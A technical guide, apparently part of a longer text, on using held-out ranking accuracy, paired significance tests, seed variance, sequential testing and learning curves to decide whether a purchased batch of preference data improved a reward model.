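Suppose the preferred answer to a held-out prompt has a log-probability of −60 under the policy and −58 under the reference, so its log-ratio is −2. The other answer has log-probabilities of −50 and −45, so its log-ratio is −5. The preferred answer's log-ratio is higher by 3, so the model ranks the pair correctly. The policy is still far more likely to write the other answer, so comparing raw log-probabilities would give the opposite result, partly because longer answers usually have lower probabilities. The team therefore has to keep the reference model. With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.3 and the implied preference is 57%. Changing β in this calculation would change the log loss and the ECE but not the accuracy.

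A DPO policy's implicit reward tends to be less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the two fitted the training data about equally well. On five test sets unlike the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also treats this weaker generalisation as common, but separates it from whether DPO or RLHF produces the better policy. A team comparing batches should use the same kind of model for both runs, because the difference between a reward model and a DPO policy could hide the effect of a good batch.

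### How the test set changes the answer

Two thousand pairs is an ordinary size for a test set. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models on unfamiliar preferences, uses between 915 and 2,332 test pairs from each of four public datasets. The contents of the test set matter at least as much as its size. Meta's final helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness pairs, 72.0% on Anthropic's and 80.0% on a dataset built from Reddit posts. Other models scored lower on the same Meta pairs, with GPT-4 at 58.6% and two public reward models at 52.8% and 53.8%.

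Much of the variation comes from how close the answers are. For the pairs that Meta held out from its weekly batches, Touvron and colleagues report accuracy by how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer:

| Rater's preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Better | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 52.2% |
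| All helpfulness pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |

The growing share of near-ties in later Llama 2 batches would lower average accuracy even if the reward model stayed the same. Suppose an early test set contains 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the four kinds of pair, from strongest preference to weakest. The helpfulness model would score 65.6%. If a later test set contains 10%, 25%, 35% and 30%, the same model would score 62.7%. This 2.9-point drop is larger than the two-point gain in the running example. A new reward model could therefore be a point better on every kind of pair and still score lower on the later set than the old one did on the earlier set.

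Testing both reward models on the same pairs prevents this mistake. To follow accuracy over several months, the team should record it for each strength of preference and average the results using a fixed mix of strengths. It should also keep the same rule for ties and weak preferences, because dropping such pairs removes hard cases and tends to raise accuracy.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most for improving the policy. This makes sense early in a project, when the policy still writes many plainly bad answers, but is less convincing later, when the reward model must mostly choose between good answers. A new batch that improves accuracy only on the "significantly better" pairs may do little for a policy that rarely writes answers as bad as the rejected ones in those pairs.

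A reward model can get some pairs right by relying on superficial features such as length. If people prefer the longer answer in 65% of the test pairs, a rule that always picks the longer one scores 65%. The team should calculate that figure before interpreting its own reward model's accuracy of 70% or 72%. For Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues filtered pairs by how much the answers differed in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to rely on those features.

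### A table of model versions against batches

Scoring every version of the reward model on every batch reveals more. Nie and colleagues did this with four batches from late 2024, training each version on all the data available up to the date in its name. The columns show accuracy on the static pairs, in which raters judged the last answer in a recorded conversation. Bold figures are for the newest batch in that version's training data.

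| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | **0.725** | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.652 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | **0.721** | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | **0.725** | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | **0.742** | 0.746 |

The last column shows the most favorable trend, a steady rise from 0.652 to 0.746, but much of that rise reflects how much of the test set each model's training data covered. The test set for this column combines all four batches. The September model had trained on only the first batch, and the December model had trained on all four.

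The December batch column separates the two effects. The first three models were trained without that batch and scored 0.575, 0.555 and 0.619 on it. Once it was added to training, accuracy rose to 0.742. So adding the October and November batches improved accuracy on the December batch by 4.4 points in total, with a small drop along the way, while adding the December batch itself improved it by 12.3 points. Accuracy on the October and November batches rose similarly when each was added to training, from 0.572 to 0.721 for October and from 0.557 to 0.725 for November.

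The difference is even larger for pairs from live chats. On the December batch, the three earlier models scored 0.513, 0.521 and 0.546, close to chance, while the December model scored 0.669.

If the reward models had already trained on the tested pairs, some of the jump is memorisation rather than learning. Nie and colleagues don't report whether the table's test pairs overlapped with the training data. They state that they kept training conversations separate from the prompts used to compare *policies*, but that is a different test. An accuracy of 0.74 is far below what heavy memorisation would produce, but it doesn't rule out a milder effect from a single pass over the data. The scores on batches that a model had not yet trained on don't have this problem, because those pairs came from later deliveries.

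Even if Meta did hold the pairs out, the jump would overstate how much a batch helps on future data. Pairs from the same delivery share raters, topics and the models that wrote the answers, so a reward model can learn patterns that won't recur in later deliveries. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences, since later data did little for accuracy on earlier batches. Three more deliveries raised accuracy on the September batch by only 1.7 points.

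The gain within a batch still has some value, because a useful reward model needs to do well on what the policy writes both at the start of its next round of training and afterwards. If the current policy wrote the batch's answers, a held-out part of the batch resembles what it writes at the start. The next batch, written by the policy that comes out of that training, resembles what it writes afterwards.

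The team in the running example can find out how much of a gain depends on particular raters by training without any pairs from five of its 25 raters. If accuracy rises by six points on new pairs from the other 20 raters but by only two on pairs from those five, much of the gain comes from learning individual tastes.

### A public benchmark as a second opinion

All of these tests use the team's own raters and instructions. If the raters consistently prefer confident but wrong answers, a reward model that learns the same preference will score well on them all. A public benchmark with independently checked answers can reveal this error.

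Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built one from 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the developers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule |
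| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a person checked each item |
| Safety | 450 | It helps or refuses as appropriate | Written criteria, then people |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question that the user asked | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | People checked the answers |

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that real users asked chatbots. The developers also checked that none of the prompts appeared in twenty widely used tests of language models. Otherwise, a reward model's training data might have included the questions.

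Except in the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. Random guessing gets 25%. If a model scores the right answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it scores the right answer above all three only 51% of the time. A benchmark score of 51% is therefore not worse than 72% accuracy on held-out pairs, because the two scores aren't directly comparable.

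The Ties domain partly tests score gaps. A policy asked to name a colour of the rainbow could correctly reply "red" or "green". A good reward model scores every correct colour above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread among the correct answers. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the gap of 1.6 is larger than the spread of 0.4. If "green" scored only 1.2, the order would still be correct, but a policy trained on those scores would learn to say "red" nearly every time.

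The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus. Looking at each domain separately is better. The highest overall score Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, from a model that scored 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instruction following.

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on growing samples of four public datasets. Larger samples improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but they often made no difference to the score on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, and SafeRLHF was best for safety.

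Malik and colleagues later got a more encouraging result from varied data. They trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, one that helped more with focus and safety and one that helped more with factuality. Combining the collections gave a better average score than using either alone for every starting model they tried. Together, the two studies suggest that a batch is more likely to raise a benchmark score if it covers something the old data lacked than if it adds more of the same.

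An unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence against a new batch of preference data, because the batch may not cover what the benchmark tests. A team that buys data about cooking advice, for example, has no reason to expect progress in mathematics. A clear fall in one domain, particularly factuality, is more informative because it may mean that raters are rewarding answers that sound right, even when they are wrong. A benchmark also can't measure the tastes of the team's own users, and its scores may not predict the quality of the trained policy.

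### Four tests to run each time

Four test sets are enough for most decisions. The team should score the old-only and full reward models on the old held-out pairs, on pairs set aside from the new batch, on the next delivery before anyone trains on it, and on one outside benchmark. The third test takes a week's wait but no extra labels. These results are invented:

| Test set | Old-only run | Full run |
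|---|---|---|
| 2,000 old held-out pairs | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| 1,000 pairs set aside from the new batch | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| Next week's delivery | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 58.0% | 57.5% |

A vendor would quote the six-point gain on the new batch, but the two-point gain on the next delivery is the better guide to whether another batch would help. The change on RewardBench 2 is too small to mean much. For the first three sets, the team should also record log loss, accuracy by strength of preference, and the calibration table.

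If the full run does better on the new pairs but worse on the old ones, the team should use the old pairs planted in the delivery to check whether the raters' standard has changed. If it does better only on the pairs set aside from the new batch, the team should test it on pairs from raters who were left out of training before buying more from the same group. If accuracy doesn't change on any test set but log loss falls on next week's delivery, the reward model has still learned something about people's preferences from the batch, and the team should do a policy run with that model before deciding that the batch was wasted.

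## Telling a real gain from chance

Suppose the gain in the running example were smaller, with the old reward model ranking 1,400 of the 2,000 held-out pairs correctly and the new one 1,424. Accuracy would then rise from 70.0% to 71.2%. A different set of 2,000 pairs would give a somewhat different result, so the team needs to know whether chance alone could explain the 24 extra correct rankings.

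### The paired test

Both models ranked the same pairs, so the team can sort the pairs by which model was right:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,294 | 106 |
| Old model wrong | 130 | 470 |

On 1,764 pairs, the models are both right or both wrong. The whole difference comes from the 236 disagreement pairs, which the models rank in opposite order. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

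z = (130 − 106) / √(130 + 106) = 24 / 15.4 = 1.56

Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, or a z of 1.96, so the result is inconclusive. Some researchers subtract one from the difference before dividing, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). That would give a z of 1.50 here. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the test detects real differences more often without this correction.

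A team that kept only the two accuracies would have to treat them as results from separate test sets. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.0 point, the difference has one of 1.44 points, and z is only 1.2 / 1.44 = 0.83. The unpaired test accounts for the chance that one model got easier pairs, which couldn't have happened here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, therefore recommends paired tests whenever two models answer the same questions. Paired tests need no extra testing of the models, but the team has to save the result for every pair, not only the average.

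### How many test pairs the team needs

To plan a larger test, we can score each pair +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The variance of the scores is almost exactly the share of pairs on which the models disagree, 236 / 2,000 = 0.118. With n pairs, the standard error of the gain is therefore √(0.118 / n), or 0.77 percentage points for 2,000 pairs.

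A measured gain is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, luck would push the measured gain below the line half of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all:

0.012 = 2.80 × √(0.118 / n)

n = 2.80² × 0.118 / 0.012² ≈ 6,400

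An unpaired test would need about 22,600 pairs. Label noise is already included, because 1.2 points is the gain as measured with imperfect labels.

In an example with a similar variance, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. A gain of 1.2 points is 2.5 times smaller, so detecting it takes more than six times as many questions (2.5² = 6.25).

With 2,000 pairs, the team has only about a 34% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points. The smallest gain it can detect with 80% power is about 2.15 points. This calculation is best done before the test, using the disagreement rate from an earlier pair of reward models.

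### Labelling only the disagreement pairs

Buying 6,400 labels at $1.30 each would cost $8,320, but the team only needs labels for the pairs on which the two reward models disagree. Reward models can score unlabelled answers, so the team can find those pairs first. It draws 6,400 fresh prompts, has the current policy write two answers to each, and scores them all with both reward models. If the disagreement rate stays at 11.8%, the raters will need to label about 760 pairs, which will cost about $990.

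If the new model is right on 418 of those 760 pairs and the old one on 342, z is 76 / √760 = 2.76. The gain is 76 / 6,400, or 1.2 percentage points. Labeling the other 5,640 pairs would add expense without changing either number.

This works only if the team draws the pairs at random from the kinds of prompts it cares about and filters them only afterward. If an engineer starts with prompts that the old model is known to handle badly, the new model will probably win even if it is no better overall. The team also has to freeze both models before drawing the pairs and record how many pairs it drew. Without that total, it can tell which model is better but not by how much.

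Disagreement pairs alone can't be used to measure either model's overall accuracy. In this example, the new model is right on 55% of them and the old one on 45%, although both are right on about 70% of all pairs. Medical statisticians call a similar problem verification bias. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the example of a stress test for heart disease. Doctors often order a definitive examination for patients who test positive but rarely for those who test negative, so accuracy calculated only from the examined patients would be misleading.

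Measuring log loss and calibration also requires labels on pairs that both models rank the same way, because both measures depend on the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared classifiers in 108 settings on nine datasets. Labels on the cases where the classifiers disagreed were always enough to decide which was more accurate, but never enough to decide which did better on a measure that also took confidence into account.

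Collecting one label per pair is usually still the better use of the budget. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves this for deciding which of two classifiers is better. Here, the team can easily get more disagreement pairs by generating and scoring more answers.

### Repeating the training runs

The paired test compares two particular reward models, which is enough if the team is only choosing which of them to use. To know whether the batch of preference data helped, and whether to buy more like it, the team also has to consider that training the same recipe again with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model, because the seed determines the order of the training data and the starting values of any new layers.

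Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what can happen without this check. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, saw little improvement in accuracy, and built five more training datasets to raise it. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect they had been trying to explain. They would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power.

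Reward models seem to be steadier. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the RewardBench 2 scores of five reward models that differed only in their seeds had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Within individual domains, the standard deviation ranged from 1.9 points for factuality to 7.2 for Ties. With an overall standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a gap of 1.2 points could easily arise by chance. Five runs with the same seed differed by only 0.4 points, but fixing the seed hides the variation between seeds, and a different seed might have led to a different conclusion about the batch.

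To estimate the spread, the team trains the old-only and full versions three times each and calculates the standard deviation within each group. Three runs give a very rough estimate, so it should combine the two groups and add results from earlier weeks if the recipe hasn't changed. With k runs of each version, the standard error of the average gain is approximately

√(test error² + 2 × seed spread² / k)

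The 2 is there because both versions vary. Suppose the seed spread is 0.6 points and the average gain remains 1.2:

| Runs of each version | Error from the 2,000 test pairs | Error from seeds | Total error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.40 |

This slightly overstates the total error because differences between seeds also create some of the disagreement pairs, but overstating the error is safer than understating it.

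More test labels can't make up for too few training runs. With 6,400 pairs and one run of each version, z would be only 1.26. The team would have a very precise estimate of how the two models differ but couldn't tell whether the batch caused the difference. With five runs of each, z would be 2.09. So 6,400 pairs is a minimum for judging a batch. Using several runs also requires somewhat more labels, because the team needs a label wherever any model trained only on the old data disagrees with any model trained on the old data plus the batch.

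The opposite mistake is to measure only the spread across seeds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that repeated runs on the same questions can't show how the result would change with different questions. Five full models might all beat five old-only models on these 2,000 pairs because the pairs happen to suit them.

The team can check how large a gap chance produces by running the whole comparison on two models trained only on the old data with different seeds, since the new batch can't have affected either one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples of the same model. If the team's null comparisons regularly produce gaps of a point or more, a gap of 1.2 points is poor evidence that the new batch helped.

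Policies can vary more from run to run than reward models. *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies on two objectives, with three runs for each. One measured effect ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 across three runs of the same objective, a wider spread than the difference between the objectives.

### Pairs that share a conversation or a rater

The calculations so far assume that the test pairs are independent, but they aren't if the 2,000 pairs come from 500 conversations with four pairs each. A new model that has learned something about tax law may win three pairs in one conversation about tax, which is weaker evidence than winning three pairs about different subjects.

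Clustered standard errors correct for this. The team subtracts the average gain from each +1, −1 or 0 score and adds up the results within each conversation. It then squares the 500 totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by 2,000. If we ignore the small subtraction, three wins in one conversation add 3² = 9 to the sum of squares, while three wins in different conversations add only 3. A win and a loss in the same conversation cancel out.

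The correction can be large. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a test that translates the same math questions into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

For groups of equal size, a common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of pairs per group and r is the correlation between scores in the same group. With four pairs per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1.6 times as large and z falls from 1.56 to 1.23. Grouping by rater can increase the variance as much even if the correlation is tiny, because each rater labels many pairs. If 25 raters label 80 test pairs each and the correlation is 0.01, the variance is 1.79 times as large and z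 falls to 1.17.

Another method is to resample whole groups. A program draws 500 conversations at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error. The team can do the same with raters and use the larger of the two errors. With only 25 raters, the rater estimate will be rough, so it would be better still to spread the test labels over more raters.

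### Testing many topics at once

A team that finds no clear overall gain will naturally test topics such as coding, medical questions and writing separately. With 20 topics and no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the tests are independent.

Holm's method keeps the chance of *any* false alarm at or below 5%. If the team tests eight topics, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 8, the next with 0.05 / 7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the topics that pass. The team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 8, the second with 2 × 0.05 / 8, and so on, and accepts every topic up to the last one whose p-value meets its threshold.

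If coding has a p-value of 0.004, medical questions have 0.011, and all the others are above 0.05, Holm's method accepts only coding, since 0.011 is above its threshold of 0.0071. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts both, since its threshold is 0.0125. Benjamini-Hochberg is reasonable for choosing which prompts to investigate next, and Holm's is better for a claim that the team will act on without further testing. The library *evalci* (2026) can apply either method to all the comparisons a user makes, including those the user might prefer not to report.

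These corrections don't help with small samples. Splitting the 2,000 pairs equally among eight topics leaves only 250 per topic, so the test can reliably detect only gains of about six points or more within a topic. The team should choose one main measure in advance and treat the topic results as suggestions for a later test, unless it has a specific reason to expect a gain in one topic.

### Looking every week

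A similar problem arises when a team repeats one test as the labels come in. Suppose it freezes the two reward models, buys labels on more disagreement pairs every week for five weeks, and tests all the labels so far each Friday. It plans to announce a gain as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Even if the models are equally good, the team has five chances to get a p-value that low by luck, and a lucky run of early labels can lead it to announce a gain that isn't real.

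Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the false alarms add up, and how strict each test has to be to keep the overall rate at 5%:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 0.05 each time | Level each look should use instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |

These figures are for equally spaced looks at accumulating data. If the team tests a different batch on fresh pairs every week, the five tests are independent and the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Holm's method is the right correction in that case.

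Pocock illustrates the corrected level with a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was below 0.05 but above the corrected level of 0.0158. Pocock called the advantage "interesting but inconclusive", a description that would also fit the 1.2-point gain.

Using the same significance level at every look makes early stopping fairly easy but makes the final test much stricter than usual. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes two alternatives for five looks. Peto's rule requires a p-value below 0.001 at each of the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts with an extremely strict threshold and gradually relaxes it to about 0.04. Either rule suits a team that expects to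 use all its labels and would stop early only for an overwhelming result. In one design in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding an interim look with O'Brien-Fleming limits raised the maximum sample only slightly, from 500 per group to at most 519.

Test labels rarely arrive in equal batches, and a method called alpha spending allows for that. The team decides in advance how much of the 5% risk of a false positive it will have used by the time it has any given fraction of the planned labels. If it plans for 760 disagreement pairs and has 190 after the first week, that fraction is one quarter, regardless of how long the test was scheduled to take.

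A team can also stop early because success has become unlikely. Suppose the new model has won only 180 of the first 380 disagreement pairs. Even if its true gain is 1.2 points, the chance of a significant result after all 760 is about 3%. Ciolino and colleagues give 10% to 20% as the typical threshold below which a test is stopped. This rule doesn't add false alarms, but it will occasionally end a test that would have succeeded.

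A team that can't say in advance how often it will check its results needs an "anytime-valid" test, which keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% however many times the team checks. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), ordinary methods wrongly ranked six equally good models in 30% to 51% of simulated runs when the results were checked 200 times, compared with 1.6% for an anytime-valid method. Clustered standard errors, which allow for several answers from each person, don't solve the problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) used them in simulated surveys where people chose between two options, much as raters do, and frequent checking still severely inflated false alarms.

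The team in the running example has already looked at its 2,000 pairs once. If it buys more labels because the result was nearly significant, the simplest valid approach is to test the new pairs separately.

### Three possible verdicts

A batch can improve the model and still give a p-value above 0.05. With 2,000 test pairs, this would happen to about two thirds of batches that truly add 1.2 points. A team that rejected them all would discard useful data because its test set was too small.

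The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured gain to 1.96 above, or from −0.3 to +2.7 points in the example. The batch may have done slight harm, or it may have helped more than anyone hoped. The team should compare this interval with the smallest gain that would matter, which it has to choose before seeing the result. That margin depends on the price of the batch and on what extra data usually brings. With a margin of one point, the rule is:

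1. If the whole interval is below one point, the batch did not help by a margin that matters.
2. Otherwise, if the whole interval is above zero, the batch helped.
3. Otherwise, the team cannot tell.

Here is the rule applied to four invented results, all with a disagreement rate of 11.8%:

| Measured gain | Test pairs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 2,000 | +0.5 to +3.5 | Helped |
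| +1.2 | 2,000 | −0.3 to +2.7 | Cannot tell |
| +0.1 | 20,000 | −0.4 to +0.6 | Did not help by a margin that matters |
| +0.6 | 40,000 | +0.3 to +0.9 | Did not help by a margin that matters |

The last result is highly significant, but the gain is too small to be worth the cost. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a gain of 0.1 points may not justify replacing a model in production, however certain the gain is. Its method combines Pocock's limits with rules for stopping when a difference is clearly real, clearly negligible or unlikely to become clear.

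A stricter rule also requires the measured gain to reach the margin. *Maya a1* (2026) applies such a rule to a decision model, requiring both a significant McNemar test and a gain of at least five points. The trained model corrected 215 wrong answers across 951 items but got 38 previously correct ones wrong, a net gain of 18.6 points. It passed easily, but few batches of preference data will produce a result that clear.

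The interval should account for every source of error that applies. In the example, accounting for clustering by conversation and variation across three training runs of each version widens the interval from [−0.3, +2.7] to [−0.9, +3.3]. The conclusion is the same, but a result that only just counted as "helped" might no longer count after this correction.

A significant gain from a small test is likely to be an overestimate. With 2,000 pairs, only measured gains above 1.5 points are significant. If the true gain is 1.2 points, significant results will average about 2.0, because a test reaches significance only when chance raises the measured gain above 1.5. A team that budgets for the next batch of data based on such a result will probably be disappointed. A second test on fresh pairs would give a fairer estimate.

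When the verdict is "cannot tell", the team can often afford to collect more evidence. Labels for 760 disagreement pairs cost less than a tenth of the $13,000 batch, although extra training runs add to that cost. If the contract renewal deadline comes first, the team still has to decide whether to renew, and it should record the result as unknown so that nobody later cites it as evidence that the data didn't work.

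## Comparing the gain with what more data usually brings

Almost any 10,000 extra pairs should improve a reward model a little, so whether 1.2 points is a good result depends on how much the team would have gained from 10,000 more pairs of the kind it already had. The team can estimate that gain from a learning curve.

### Drawing the curve

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the amount of training data. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes the usual purpose, which is to work out from a few measured points how much data a target accuracy requires. The engineers train the reward model on growing fractions of the old pairs, chosen at random by conversation, and score every version on the same held-out pairs. These results are invented:

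| Old pairs used for training | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 66.6% |
| 10,000 | 67.9% |
| 20,000 | 68.8% |
| 40,000 | 70.0% |

Accuracy rises by roughly 1.1 points each time the data doubles, so plotting it against the amount of data on a logarithmic axis gives a nearly straight line. Going from 40,000 pairs to 50,000 is log₂(50,000 / 40,000) = 0.32 of a doubling, so the line predicts a gain of 0.32 × 1.1 = 0.35 points.

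With one run at each size and a seed spread of 0.6 points, the slope has a standard error of about 0.27 points per doubling. The prediction covers only a third of a doubling, so an error of that size changes the prediction by less than 0.1 points.

Anthropic's 2022 project took each of its curves from a single training run. The reward models were trained on each pair once at a fixed learning rate, so their accuracy after 10,000 pairs was also the accuracy of a model trained on only 10,000. This method doesn't work if the learning rate falls during training, because a model stopped halfway hasn't had the small final updates.

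The straight line can't go on forever. At a flip rate of 0.25, even a perfect reward model scores only 75%, and this line would reach 75% at about 930,000 pairs. Researchers therefore often fit a power law with an offset:

error with n pairs = a + b × n^(−c)

The offset, a, is the error that no amount of data removes. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls the power law by far the most prominent model of learning curves, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that the version with an offset often extrapolates best, with some exceptions. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) notes that omitting the offset is correct only if the error would eventually fall to zero. Four points are too few to estimate three unknowns well, and for predictions only a third of a doubling ahead, the power law and the straight line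 give nearly the same answer. Predictions several doublings ahead are much less reliable. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, describes them as less well behaved than researchers had thought.

One explanation for the flattening is that some kinds of prompt are much more common than others. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a learner that meets some situations much more often than others improves along a power law. It masters the common ones early, then waits longer and longer for examples of the rare ones.

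### Published gains per doubling

The slope of 1.1 comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which OpenAI trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If both slopes held for the running example, doubling the reward model's size would raise accuracy as much as adding 84,000 pairs. Larger models cost more to run, though. Today's starting models are also much better than those of 2020, so a team should measure both slopes itself.

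In 2022, Anthropic also found roughly straight lines for both data and model size. The lines were more regular when the researchers looked at helpfulness or harmlessness separately, but the pattern on the summarisation data was more complicated.

The largest gain per doubling comes from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of it added 2.4 to 4.7 points on average, depending on the model they trained. On all four of their datasets, larger models gained less from a doubling than smaller ones. They recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much better the full dataset does than 10% to 25% of it, which gives readers two points on the curve.

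Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving in 2023 after more than a million comparisons, and Meta concluded that more labels would help. However, the test pairs came from all the weekly batches, so the models probably improved partly because they had trained on more of those batches, as with the reward models for Meta's chat characters. Adding the same number of pairs from old policies might have helped less.

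The slope also depends on what the test measures. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. On tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers, the loss fell steadily as the data grew. On mathematics, coding and other questions with correct answers, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. On tests of subjective preference, there was no trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of those tests favour longer or richer answers, while their models became more neutral about style as training continued. These results are a reason for caution about using a slope from another study. They are weaker evidence about the data a team buys for itself, because forum voters' tastes may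 differ from those of the people who labelled the tests.

### Skywork's 40 million pairs

Adding more public preference data does not always improve a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model on each of the popular public datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data had an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

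They instead cleaned the data in two stages. They collected 40 million public pairs and started with about 80,000 of the better ones. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. People then verified some of the labels. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

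The researchers trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified pairs. For each test pair, the system then fetched similar pairs from the uncleaned pool. It fetched eight if the reward model had got the test pair wrong and two if the model had got it right with 75% confidence, so the new pairs were mostly similar to ones the model handled poorly. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar human-labelled ones. The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

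In the second stage, which needed no human annotators, the researchers trained a separate "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs only. They kept a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agreed with the gold model's ranking and with that of either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained.

The table gives average benchmark scores from an earlier version of the project:

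| Treatment of the pairs | Starting data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

A model trained with another 12 million uncleaned pairs in the second stage did not outperform the model trained on the starting data. With 290,000 cleaned pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

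More than 99% of the public pairs contain machine-written prompts or answers, and much of the labelling was automatic too, so the flat top row is weak evidence about whether buying 10,000 new judgements from trained raters would help. The gain from cleaning combines two effects, because the first stage both corrected labels and chose pairs where the reward model was weak.

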